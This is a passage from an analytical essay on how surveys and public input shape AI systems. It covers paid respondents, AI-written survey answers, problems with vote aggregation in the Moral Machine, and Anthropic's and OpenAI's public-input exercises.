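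Some people take so many surveys that researchers call them professional respondents. Tahaei and colleagues worry that such people tire and engage less. Frequent respondents seem to rush more, but there is little evidence that their answers are otherwise worse. For participation, it matters more whether they are people the AI system affects. Paid-task sites attract people looking for paid tasks, which may be acceptable for a survey about AI in general. But the benefits office needs past applicants, and someone who spends much of the day answering questionnaires may never have applied for support and has a financial reason to say they did.

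People doing related work have gone to court over their employment status. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action by people who helped improve AI models' responses for clients including Meta and OpenAI. They allege that Surge AI denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks by wrongly treating them as contractors. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports a similar claim against Mercor on behalf of more than 30,000 workers. Neither case concerns opinion surveys, but people who answer a paid survey do much the same work if their answers become training data.

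### Answers written by AI

Money can also affect how people answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, argue that people usually get nothing from answering scientific surveys except the fee, so some will be content to finish as quickly as possible. In July and August 2025, they ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and recorded when respondents copied the questions or pasted text from elsewhere. In the basic five-minute version, they suspected 8% of Prolific respondents of using AI to write answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

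The rate of pay cannot explain this gap, because Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 on both sites, or $15 an hour if the survey took the planned five minutes. Mechanical Turk had problems with data quality long before chatbots, and about 41% of its respondents in this test came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Each group had only around 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

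The suspected AI answers also differed in substance. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11.1% of the suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the other respondents. The suspected users were also more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms, although this question was multiple-choice, so careless clicking might explain the result. A company that took the answers at face value could easily underestimate how much people mind surveillance.

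Countermeasures had mixed effects. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no suspected cases when they asked people not to use AI, but the basic version had produced only about four. After disabling copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents had used AI, far fewer than before, but 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

Detection is likely to get harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors catch simple uses of AI but do little better than chance against AI agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues worked better. Pew Research Center (2026) found that trap questions and automated screening removed some bogus respondents and improved the data somewhat. Matching people to voter records slightly increased the error,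 mainly because it excluded genuine respondents, such as those who declined to give a name or address.

Checks for AI-written answers can also harm honest respondents. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written text. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions and seven had withheld payment, often because of signs such as a fluent style, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable. Someone who writes well could therefore lose the fee and some of their standing on the platform.

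People also use AI to answer surveys for reasons other than payment. Velutharambath and colleagues recruited 155 researchers through mailing lists, social media and direct contact instead of a paid panel, and nine of them admitted using AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

### Would it be better not to pay?

Arnstein gives good reason to doubt that unpaid surveys are closer to real participation, despite the troubles payment brings. In the poor American neighbourhoods she described in 1969, surveyors called so often that residents were fed up with them. One woman complained, "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions", except that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while her washing went undone. Some communities began to demand a fee for research interviews.

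Her survey was also a transaction, but only the surveyor was paid. A fee would have compensated her for the lost washing day, but it would not have addressed the other half of her complaint, that nothing ever happened.

Unpaid surveys also favour people with time to spare. Birhane and colleagues note that invitations to participate typically miss the worst-off, including people who have no time to look for such opportunities. Some organisations pay for interviews but not for surveys. Under the JUST Centre's *Paying research participants policy*, someone who gives a one-hour interview receives a £27.50 voucher, while people who complete an online survey get no individual payment and at most entry into a prize draw. An hourly rate would already account for a survey being shorter, since ten minutes at the interview rate comes to about £4.58. The more likely reason for the difference is that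 a survey may have thousands of respondents.

However, an applicant who is short of money might find it hard to refuse a large sum from the office that decides their claim. LSE's *Payments and benefits to research participants* (2026) distinguishes incentives, reimbursement, compensation and benefits. Using these distinctions, the office could cover an applicant's expenses and pay fairly for their time without offering enough to overcome a real wish to refuse. It could also make clear that answering has no bearing on the claim. With those precautions, paying seems better than not paying, at least when the people who write and analyse the survey are salaried.

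Arnstein remarks that hiring poor residents can occur on any rung of the ladder. The same is true of paying respondents. An agency might pay people to answer questions designed to produce good publicity, or it might pay residents for the evenings they spend running a programme.

### One contact or several

A paid survey can involve repeated contact. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a survey of workers on the task platforms Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Toloka about longitudinal studies, in which the same people return for further sessions. Researchers can pay people for each session and learn how their views change. Unpaid questionnaires can also be brief and have no follow-up.

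After its survey, the benefits office adopted a six-month income average without going back to applicants. That average overstates the current income of someone who lost a job last month. Applicants might well have noticed this if the office had shown them the new rule, but paying them more for the first questionnaire would not have helped.

Repeated contact isn't enough, since people who supply a company with clicks every day have no say in what it builds. Payment doesn't rule out a real say either. Jurors usually receive a small payment, and they still decide the verdict. If the benefits office raised what it pays applicants from $5 to $50, it would show more respect for their time but give them no more influence over the model.

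## What people can say in a survey and how answers are combined

However much the benefits office pays applicants, they can answer only the questions on its form, mostly by choosing among answers the office wrote. The office also decides whose forms to collect and how to combine them. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral*, a paper by Kim, Bogucka and Quercia in the October 2026 conference proceedings of AAAI, a society for AI research, is about projects that poll people on moral dilemmas and train an AI system on their votes. Before anyone votes, the developers choose which features of a dilemma to ask about, whom to ask and how to frame the questions. Surveys on more ordinary subjects involve the same choices, which can determine much of the result before anyone answers.

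### The options on the list

In poor American neighbourhoods in the 1960s, repeated surveys found that housewives most wanted small, safe playgrounds for young children. Arnstein objected that most of the women did not know what else the programme could pay for. They kept their requests modest, hoping to get at least something useful. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

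The women probably meant what they said, and the surveyors may well have counted correctly. But the women were choosing among the things they expected to get, and the mistake was to treat this as a choice among everything the programme could have paid for. Arnstein did not test whether they would have preferred insurance, but a surveyor could, by adding it to the list that half the respondents see. A blank box for other suggestions would have helped less, because people can't ask for a programme they don't know is possible.

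Some survey questions are too easy to agree with. At a meeting in New Haven about a proposed neighbourhood grant, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against each part of the proposal, such as a health clinic. One observer thought this was like asking who was in favour of motherhood. Officials presented each item separately, without its cost or any alternative, so the show of hands revealed little about what residents would have spent the money on. A questionnaire that asks whether AI should be safe, fair and respectful of privacy has the same weakness, and a developer could cite the high scores to support almost any product.

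Arnstein contrasts New Haven with Denver, where planners had assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein still classes this as consultation, but the residents could tell the planners that they had misunderstood the problem. A form asking which consumer education topics residents preferred would have produced only a ranking of those topics.

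Adding options to a survey can also change its result. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes two experiments, with 31 participants in all, in which people chose the most appropriate response to a moral dilemma. One experiment offered only the two original options, while the other added a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem. A compromise can win only if it is offered, but offering it can also change which of the original options comes out ahead. If 55 people out of 100 prefer A and 45 prefer B, A wins. If an added compromise attracts 30 of A's supporters and 10 of B's, it wins with 40 votes, and B now leads A by 35 to 25 even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

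### Wording and information

Even with the same options, an answer can depend on who or what the question is about. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) notes that people do not always judge humans and AI systems identically, and also considers how people judge the systems' designers. The benefits office could ask what a caseworker should do when an applicant's records conflict, what the software should do, or what the programmers should make the software do. Applicants might hold a caseworker to a different standard from a program. No version of the question is obviously the right one, so the office could put each to a different third of the respondents and publish any differences, instead of picking one and presenting the answers as applicants' values.

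Respondents also depend on the organiser for facts. Arnstein reports that elected residents in Providence asked why a plan for six playgrounds put four in the white part of a neighbourhood that was half black. The city official replied with a long technical explanation of available land and costs per square foot. Most of the residents plainly did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed within the budget. The residents had received plenty of information, but it made them less able to object.

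A better model is America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered American voters discussed five areas of policy, including immigration and healthcare. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which uses the event's data, describes how participants answered the same questionnaire before and after receiving balanced briefing materials. Someone still has to decide what counts as balanced. The benefits office could tell applicants that its model was right 97 times in 100 or that it was wrong about three people in every hundred. Both state the same fact, but the second makes it easier to imagine being one of the three. If the office let a claimants' association write half of the briefing, it would at least not be the only one deciding which version people read.

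### Why a representative sample can drown out the people most affected

Random sampling prevents organisers from picking people who agree with them. For America in One Room, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited participants from randomly chosen addresses. This method works well for finding out what voters think, but it would suit the benefits office less well because some applicants have no fixed address and others are not registered to vote.

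Even with a perfect sample, there would be a larger problem, which is that the views of a small affected group barely change the total. If 2% of a country's adults applied for support last year, a random sample of 1,000 adults will contain about 20 applicants. If all 20 oppose the office's model and 60% of the other 980 respondents support it, measured support will be 58.8%, compared with 60% if the applicants had shared everyone else's views. That difference of 1.2 percentage points is smaller than the usual sampling error of about three points for a survey of this size. If the model wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty, the sample will contain about one person who was wrongly refused.

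This is how a representative sample is supposed to work. It gives each group the weight it has in the population, and applicants are a small group. Interviewing 100,000 people instead would show precisely what applicants think, but they would still make up only 2% of the total. A yes-or-no answer also counts the same whether the respondent has barely thought about the matter or their ability to pay the rent depends on the decision.

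Organisers can recruit extra people from a small group, which statisticians call oversampling. With 500 applicants in the survey, the office could report their views with reasonable confidence. But standard practice is to weight the applicants back down to 2% when calculating the national figure, so oversampling helps the office learn what applicants think without giving them more influence over that figure. To give them more influence, the office would have to report their answers separately, or decide beforehand not to go ahead with a model that most applicants reject.

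A defender of equal weight could reply that taxpayers pay for the benefits and have a legitimate interest in how the office awards them. Giving extra weight to "the affected" also means someone has to decide who they are, usually the organiser again. This argument seems right for a question such as how much the country should spend on support, but less convincing for one such as how an applicant can challenge a refusal, where most of the population has little at stake and no experience. In either case, reporting applicants' answers separately would take almost no extra work and would keep them from being lost in the total.

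### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is perhaps the best-known attempt to base a machine's behaviour on a mass survey. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) describes how millions of people around the world looked at pictures of two possible outcomes of an accident involving a self-driving car and chose the one they preferred. In one case, the car could either hit a barrier and kill several young passengers or run over two elderly pedestrians at a crossing.

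Noothigattu and colleagues then proposed a way to turn the choices into a rule that a car could follow. They describe each outcome with numbers for features such as how many people are involved and how old they are. Each respondent gets a weight for each feature, which represents how much that person cares about it. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. A program finds the weights that best reproduce each person's choices, then averages them across all respondents. The car chooses whichever outcome scores higher on the average weights.

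The pictures left out some things a real car could do, such as warning the pedestrians or using an emergency brake, as Feffer (2023) mentions in a summary of the research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Someone who thought manufacturers should spend their money on better brakes instead of on deciding whom to kill had no way to say so. Like the mothers' choice of playgrounds, the votes show what people preferred from a list someone else had drawn up.

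After the votes are collected, someone still has to decide whether to count each person or each country as one voter. Averaging over individuals gives more weight to countries where more people visited the website. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reuses the same data but treats each country as a single voter with its own list of 24 weights, so a country of half a million people counts as much as one of a billion. Respondents did not choose how their answers would be combined, though either method could be called democratic.

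### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer and colleagues examined the averaging step with a simple model in which the population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow of length one (a unit vector) whose direction represents the group's values. The groups disagree more as the angle between their arrows widens, from agreeing about every dilemma at 0 degrees to agreeing about none at 180 degrees. The average is the sum of the two arrows, each multiplied by its group's share of the population. Only the direction of this average matters, because the car just picks whichever of two outcomes scores higher.

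The model also assumes that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions. Two groups then disagree about a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. In two dimensions, the average lies somewhere between the two groups' arrows. The car goes against the majority only in the dilemmas that separate the majority's arrow from the average, and in every one of those it sides with the minority. The result is a simple formula:

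*minority's share of disputes = angle between the majority's arrow and the average ÷ angle between the two groups' arrows*

If the majority's arrow points due east and a 30% minority's points due north, the average has an eastward part of 0.7 and a northward part of 0.3. It points 23.2 degrees north of east, since the tangent of that angle is 0.3 ÷ 0.7. The two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, so the minority wins about 26% of disputes (23.2 ÷ 90), somewhat less than its 30% share of the population.

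At 150 degrees, the minority's arrow points mostly west and cancels much of the majority's. The eastward part of the average shrinks to 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.87, or 0.44, and the northward part is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The average points only 18.8 degrees away from the majority, which is about 12.5% of the 150 degrees between the two groups.

| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
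|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4.3% |

A minority that nearly agrees with the majority thus gets close to its proportional share but has little to dispute, while one that disagrees about almost everything loses nearly every time. The car follows the majority's wishes slightly more often when the groups are further apart, in about 87% of all dilemmas at an angle of 90 degrees and about 90% at 150 degrees.

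Whether this is unfair depends on the alternative. If people voted on each dilemma separately, a 70% majority would win every dispute, so averaging gives the minority more influence than majority rule would. Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with proportional influence, and someone who thinks majorities should settle such questions need not object if the minority gets less than its proportional share. But an organiser who presents the average as a blend of everybody's values should be concerned, because readers will assume that 30% of the people supplied 30% of the result.

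Real groups are not uniform and real dilemmas are not spread evenly, so an actual survey would probably not produce exactly 26% or 12.5%. Feffer and colleagues say they assumed uniform groups only to make the analysis clear, and that the problems do not simply disappear when people within a group differ.

### Strategic answers

So far, both groups have reported their values honestly, but a group can sometimes win more disputes by misreporting them. In the 150-degree case, if the majority stays honest, the minority does best by reporting an arrow at about 115 degrees, which makes it look more moderate than it is. Less of its arrow is then cancelled by the majority's, and it wins about 17% of disputes instead of 12.5%.

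The majority has a stronger reply. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants, whatever the minority reports. If a 30% minority's arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the majority needs to report an arrow about 25 degrees further from the minority than its real one. The minority's honest report then pulls the average back to the majority's real arrow, and the majority wins every dispute.

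They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports such that neither group could do better by changing only its own. Whenever an equilibrium exists in which each group sticks to a single report, the majority gets the outcome it wants. Such an equilibrium may not exist if the groups are close in size and their values are nearly opposite. With a 30% minority, it disappears once the angle between the groups' values reaches about 155 degrees, and with a 45% minority, at about 125 degrees.

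According to Feffer and colleagues, members of a group don't have to conspire for this to happen, but they need to know roughly where the average points and how large each group is. Someone who answers one anonymous questionnaire is unlikely to know either, so strategic answers are probably a minor worry in most surveys about AI. They could matter more if organised groups took part in repeated surveys and saw the results each time. The loss to a minority arises even if everyone answers honestly.

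### Other ways to combine answers

Feffer and colleagues discuss two kinds of median as replacements for the average. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, but people can sometimes still gain by misreporting. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately, and no individual can gain by lying, although a group acting together sometimes can. In the two-group model, however, the middle value always belongs to the majority, so the majority gets its way whenever the groups disagree, even if everyone is honest.

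A method called randomised dictatorship does better on both counts. The organiser picks one person at random and applies that person's weights to everybody. People have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are picked, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting its way. But economists have called the method "unattractive" because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person selected. A single draw would also give the minority either everything or nothing. Drawing a new person for every dilemma would spread the minority's wins more evenly, but then two identical cases could end differently, which a benefits office would have trouble explaining to an applicant it refused.

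Feffer and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Richard Zeckhauser that no voting system based on self-interested ballots can both avoid dictatorship and guarantee a result that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. They conclude that people with conflicting values may also need ways to debate and reconcile them, and they cite work arguing that voting combined with discussion can produce better outcomes than voting alone. An organiser who has only completed forms cannot hold that discussion, but can still announce the counting rule before seeing the answers, so that nobody can suspect the organiser of choosing the rule that gave the most convenient result.

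### Asking the same person again

All of these rules assume that a person's answer reflects a settled view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this assumption by asking the same people, in up to ten sessions, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time.

Some of the changed answers may have been careless. But someone torn between two patients may also honestly choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday. A form with two boxes records a firm conviction and a very slight preference in the same way. Asking people how sure they are, or letting them say they can't decide, would preserve some of the difference.

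Unstable answers matter less for the overall percentages in a large survey than for a system that learns each person's values, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out across many people. Some researchers use active learning, in which a program chooses each new question based on the person's earlier answers, to learn more from fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that this often assumes stable preferences. If preferences change, an answer that the person would have reversed the next day may determine what the program asks afterwards.

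People may also change an answer because they have learned something or heard a good argument. America in One Room asked its questions twice so that researchers could look for such changes. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Pierson, which concluded that discussion influences people's views on whether algorithms are fair. But the kidney experiment suggests that some people will change their answers without hearing any new reasons. To find out what a briefing achieved, researchers need to compare people who received it with people who answered twice without it.

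Letting people explain their answers would help distinguish a considered change from a careless one. An applicant might say in March that wrongly refusing someone is the worse mistake, and in June that wrongly paying someone is. The applicant may have misread the question. Or the office may have overpaid the applicant in April and demanded the money back in May, which the model's designers would want to know. The ticks on the form would be the same in either case, but one written sentence could explain the change. Somebody would have to read thousands of such sentences, though, and paid respondents may get a chatbot to write theirs, as Xu and Malkin found.

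### Language models as respondents

Some researchers ask a language model to answer in place of people. *Before You Poll with LLMs* sets out a way to test this against America in One Room. The researchers give the model a persona for each of the 526 voters who took part, using 13 facts such as age, income, party and type of housing. The model answers 72 questions as that persona, both with and without the briefing, and the researchers compare its answers with the real voters' answers. GPT-5.1 did the full test, and three other models answered 20 questions each for 100 personas.

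A model's accuracy at simulating people's answers depends on which answers it is compared with. It might reproduce the national percentages while getting many individuals wrong, or match people's first answers but not the ones they gave after a briefing. If individuals change 10% to 18% of their own answers to hard questions, no simulation can match them every time.

Good overall accuracy is least reassuring for small groups. In the earlier example, where applicants made up 2% of the population, a simulation could get every applicant wrong and still miss the national figure by no more than two points. None of the 13 facts records whether a person has applied for support or whether a computer has wrongly refused it. The model would have to guess about that experience from income, housing and employment, and might produce a stereotype of a poor tenant. In a paper in the AAAI proceedings, Liga,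 Yu and colleagues ask whether language models mirror human moral diversity or "merely caricature it".

In a simulated discussion, the instructions can also cause models to change their answers. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), models rate arguments and rank policies before and after a discussion among themselves. The prompt for the second round includes the transcript, the model's previous answers, and an instruction to update those answers "based on the deliberation". A person could read that instruction and decide to change nothing. If a model's ratings change, the cause may be the arguments or just the instruction. *Before You Poll with LLMs* avoids this problem by never showing the model its earlier answers, although some differences between the two rounds may then be random variation.

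The same question arises when models help to write policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that drafts a policy and revises it in response to representatives' opinions. The model must make real changes, usually shifting at least one priority by ten percentage points or more, unless the representatives clearly favour the current draft. A ten-point shift is therefore weak evidence that the representatives had a strong case. The rule's advantage is that it obliges the drafter to respond, an obligation the benefits office never took on.

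Simulated answers could help with modest tasks, such as finding confusing questions before a real survey goes out. But even perfectly accurate simulations would not give the real applicants a say, much as a perfect forecast would not justify cancelling an election. Voters authorise someone to govern, and they can vote differently than predicted or stay at home in protest. A simulated applicant cannot authorise anything on behalf of a real one, who may not know that the simulation exists.

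An ordinary survey doesn't authorise anything either, but that is at least as much a point against the survey as one in favour of the model. Even with a poor questionnaire, real applicants can still refuse to answer, or write in the margin that the question makes no sense. If the office ignores what they wrote, they know that it asked them and can complain.

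## Whether the answers change a decision

An applicant who wants to complain that the benefits office ignored its own survey first has to find out whether it did. It would help to know what the office had still not decided when it sent out the forms, who had to respond to the answers, and what the office did differently because of them. If the office had settled everything beforehand, owed nobody a response and changed nothing, it consulted applicants without giving them any influence. Applicants did influence one part of the design, the income rule, but only because the office let them.

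The survey affected the decision if the office would have acted differently had the answers been different, but outsiders can rarely see that. Perhaps the programmers had been planning to use a six-month average anyway, and the survey gave them a convenient reason. Or applicants might have approved of the whole plan, in which case nothing would have changed even in an office that was ready to listen. Cases are most informative when respondents and the organiser wanted different things. Tahaei and colleagues ask what happens if researchers disagree with the responses they get, and point out that researchers are free to use, report or disregard any part of them.

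### New Haven and Denver

The show of hands in New Haven does badly on all three questions. Officials had already written the proposal. When members of the Hill Parents Association demanded to know why residents had not helped write it, the director of the local anti-poverty agency replied that it was only a bid for federal planning money and promised that residents would be deeply involved once the money came through. The director and a colleague ran the meeting alone, with no neighbourhood representative on the stage, and told the audience that the meeting was an example of "participation in planning", which the vote was supposed to prove. Arnstein mentions no resulting change to the proposal.

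The director's reply had some basis, since a bid for planning money leaves most of the planning undone and a promise to involve people later can be sincere. But residents had no way to hold the agency to that promise, and in the meantime the agency could present their raised hands as approval. According to Arnstein, deep suspicion at the meeting and a long history of similar exercises led residents to demand control of the programme.

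In Denver, residents persuaded the planners to replace consumer education with credit institutions. This is good evidence of influence, because the two sides had disagreed and the residents' view prevailed. But it doesn't show that residents had any power to insist, since less open-minded planners could have heard the same arguments and kept their original plan. The account also comes from the programme's technical director, who had some reason to present it favourably. The same caution applies to public input at AI companies, because most of the evidence about it comes from the companies.

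### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was then training its Claude models with a "constitution", a written list of principles that its employees had put together. During training, a grader model compares two possible replies and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the chatbot learns to give replies of that kind. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives the company's "outsized role" in choosing a chatbot's values as the reason for the experiment.

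*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper on the same project, describes the method in more detail. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because they depended on a survey company's demographic tools. They admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because pilot participants without it had been confused and submitted off-topic statements.

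Screening participants for familiarity with generative AI matters in a project about the public. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. This excluded people who had not been following the news, even if their employer was about to replace them with a chatbot.

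The organisers invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, by choosing to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but that seems to be the average per statement.) Participants had much more freedom than in an ordinary questionnaire because they wrote most of the statements.

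The Collective Intelligence Project then narrowed down the results without the participants. Following criteria it had set in advance, it removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Some of the deleted statements fell outside the scope of the exercise, which covered only how the chatbot should behave. For example, one participant wanted to keep AI away from people with a criminal record, which concerns who should have access to the product.

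To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second:

*score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B*

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81 and qualifies, while one supported by everyone in one group and 70% of the other scores 0.70 and does not. Support of 85% in each group scores 0.7225, just below the cut-off. A statement that nobody in one group agrees with scores zero, however popular it is in the other.

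This rule protects a minority much better than the averaging used with the Moral Machine data, because either group can effectively block a statement. But neither group can get a statement adopted against the other's wishes. The groups are also based on how people voted rather than who they are, so blind users who voted like everyone else on most statements would not form a group and could not block a rule that made a chatbot harder for them to use.

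The researchers set the cut-off after the vote. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they feared a constitution of a very different length might disrupt training. This technical reason is sensible, but matching the number meant that the size of the company's existing document determined how much of the public's input they used.

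About half of the concepts and values in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and included a principle about being understanding of and adaptable to people with disabilities. Some statements failed because few people liked them, such as "AI should have emotion". Others failed because the two groups disagreed, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare.

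Leaving out both statements was consistent with the rule but does not settle the disagreement. When a user asks about compulsory vaccination, the chatbot must still answer, drawing on other principles or other parts of its training. Selecting for consensus also favours statements that, like the health clinic in New Haven, hardly anyone could oppose. A developer that adopts only such statements never has to show what it would do if the public wanted something the developer disliked.

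### Did the public's rules reach Claude?

Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias across nine social categories, especially disability status and physical appearance. Anthropic suggests the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the lower bias on disability.

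The researchers trained both models on the same set of prompts. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A principle could therefore pass moderation and the vote and still have no effect on the chatbot. Outsiders would also find the work hard to repeat. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method.

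Both were research models. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 account that Claude, its public chatbot, relied on a constitution curated by employees. A small part of the public input later reached Claude. In the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, taken from this research.

Tahaei and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that companies like Anthropic "base their AI models' behavior on survey responses". They cite Anthropic's account of the experiment, which supports the claim for one experimental model. For Claude, it supports nearly the opposite, since Anthropic presented the public constitution as an alternative to the one it was using. It would be more accurate to say that Anthropic trained a research model on public input and later borrowed one principle from that input. The accurate version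 also gives critics of surveys a stronger argument, because it shows how little of a large exercise reached the product.

The participants may not have known any of this. They were correctly told in their instructions that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot. But someone invited to pick rules for "our AI Chatbot" could easily have assumed this meant the one Anthropic offered to the public.

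To its credit, Anthropic published the data, the code and a long list of its judgement calls, including some it thought it might have got wrong. Outsiders can therefore apply a different cut-off and see which statements would have been included. The benefits office's applicants had no comparable information, and most survey respondents don't either.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its AI models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step towards broader public input. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a full account of one exercise. The company had recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

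OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good reply, without being asked to read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and looked at where the model's rankings differed from the participants'.

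People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends on which model does the ranking, because the Model Spec leaves a lot to interpretation. The model had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that data rather than from the rules it was applying. Even if the figure is right, high agreement is weak evidence that the public influenced the company, because the company has nothing to change where the public already agrees with it.

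The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI sorted the proposed changes into clarifications of what the Model Spec already intended and changes of principle. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it turned down or postponed. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) released that October shows what happened to all three.

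| Subject | OpenAI's response | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted a clearer wording | Allows it, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Rejected, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still prohibits content designed to manipulate specific people or groups |
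| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, pending research and safeguards | Still prohibits it outside contexts such as science, news and art |

The October document contains the adopted wording almost exactly as the summary gives it, so the exercise did change the published rules, but only slightly. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content, and a model that followed it properly would probably have written most of the same speeches.

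It is harder to tell whether the new wording changed any released model. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, that training may lag behind it, and that the company's models do not yet fully follow it. A participant's preference could therefore enter the Model Spec some time before it affected a conversation, or without ever noticeably affecting one.

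Both changes that OpenAI did not make would have loosened a rule that users and developers cannot override. OpenAI had warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority. This policy is reasonable for a company worried about serious harm, but it gives the public the least influence over the most important rules.

### Was OpenAI right to refuse?

OpenAI had a good argument for not following the survey on political targeting. Participants judged one reply at a time, and someone who sees a letter written to persuade one voter may find it harmless. They are unlikely to picture a campaign sending a different letter to each of ten million voters. OpenAI's reviewers considered that possibility, along with the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. If the survey had been binding, OpenAI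 would have had to permit something dangerous because of answers to a question that didn't mention the risk.

However, this defence of the decision is equally a criticism of the question. OpenAI could have gone back to participants, described the risk and asked whether they still wanted tailored political content. It could also have shown them its proposed changes. The company concedes that it never checked the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent". In one of its two drafting methods, a researcher wrote the proposals and an AI model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported them, which was less direct than asking the participants themselves.

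Going back to the original participants would have been feasible. For a follow-up study that OpenAI published in January 2026, 685 of them returned to rank new replies, some of which a model had rewritten to meet participants' criteria.

Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the outcome. Anyone who works there can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from various departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several regular sources of changes, along with problems found in testing, new policies and new products. Arnstein described a similar arrangement in the Model Cities programme, where citizens' committees could advise and plan indefinitely while city councils, which at least answered to voters, kept a final veto.

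### Asking with no decision pending

The January 2026 study also turned the participants' criteria into a public dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated each criterion from −10, for something a reply should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. Participants could add their own criteria, but only the person who added a criterion rated it, so one participant's idea could not win support from hundreds of others as it could on Polis.

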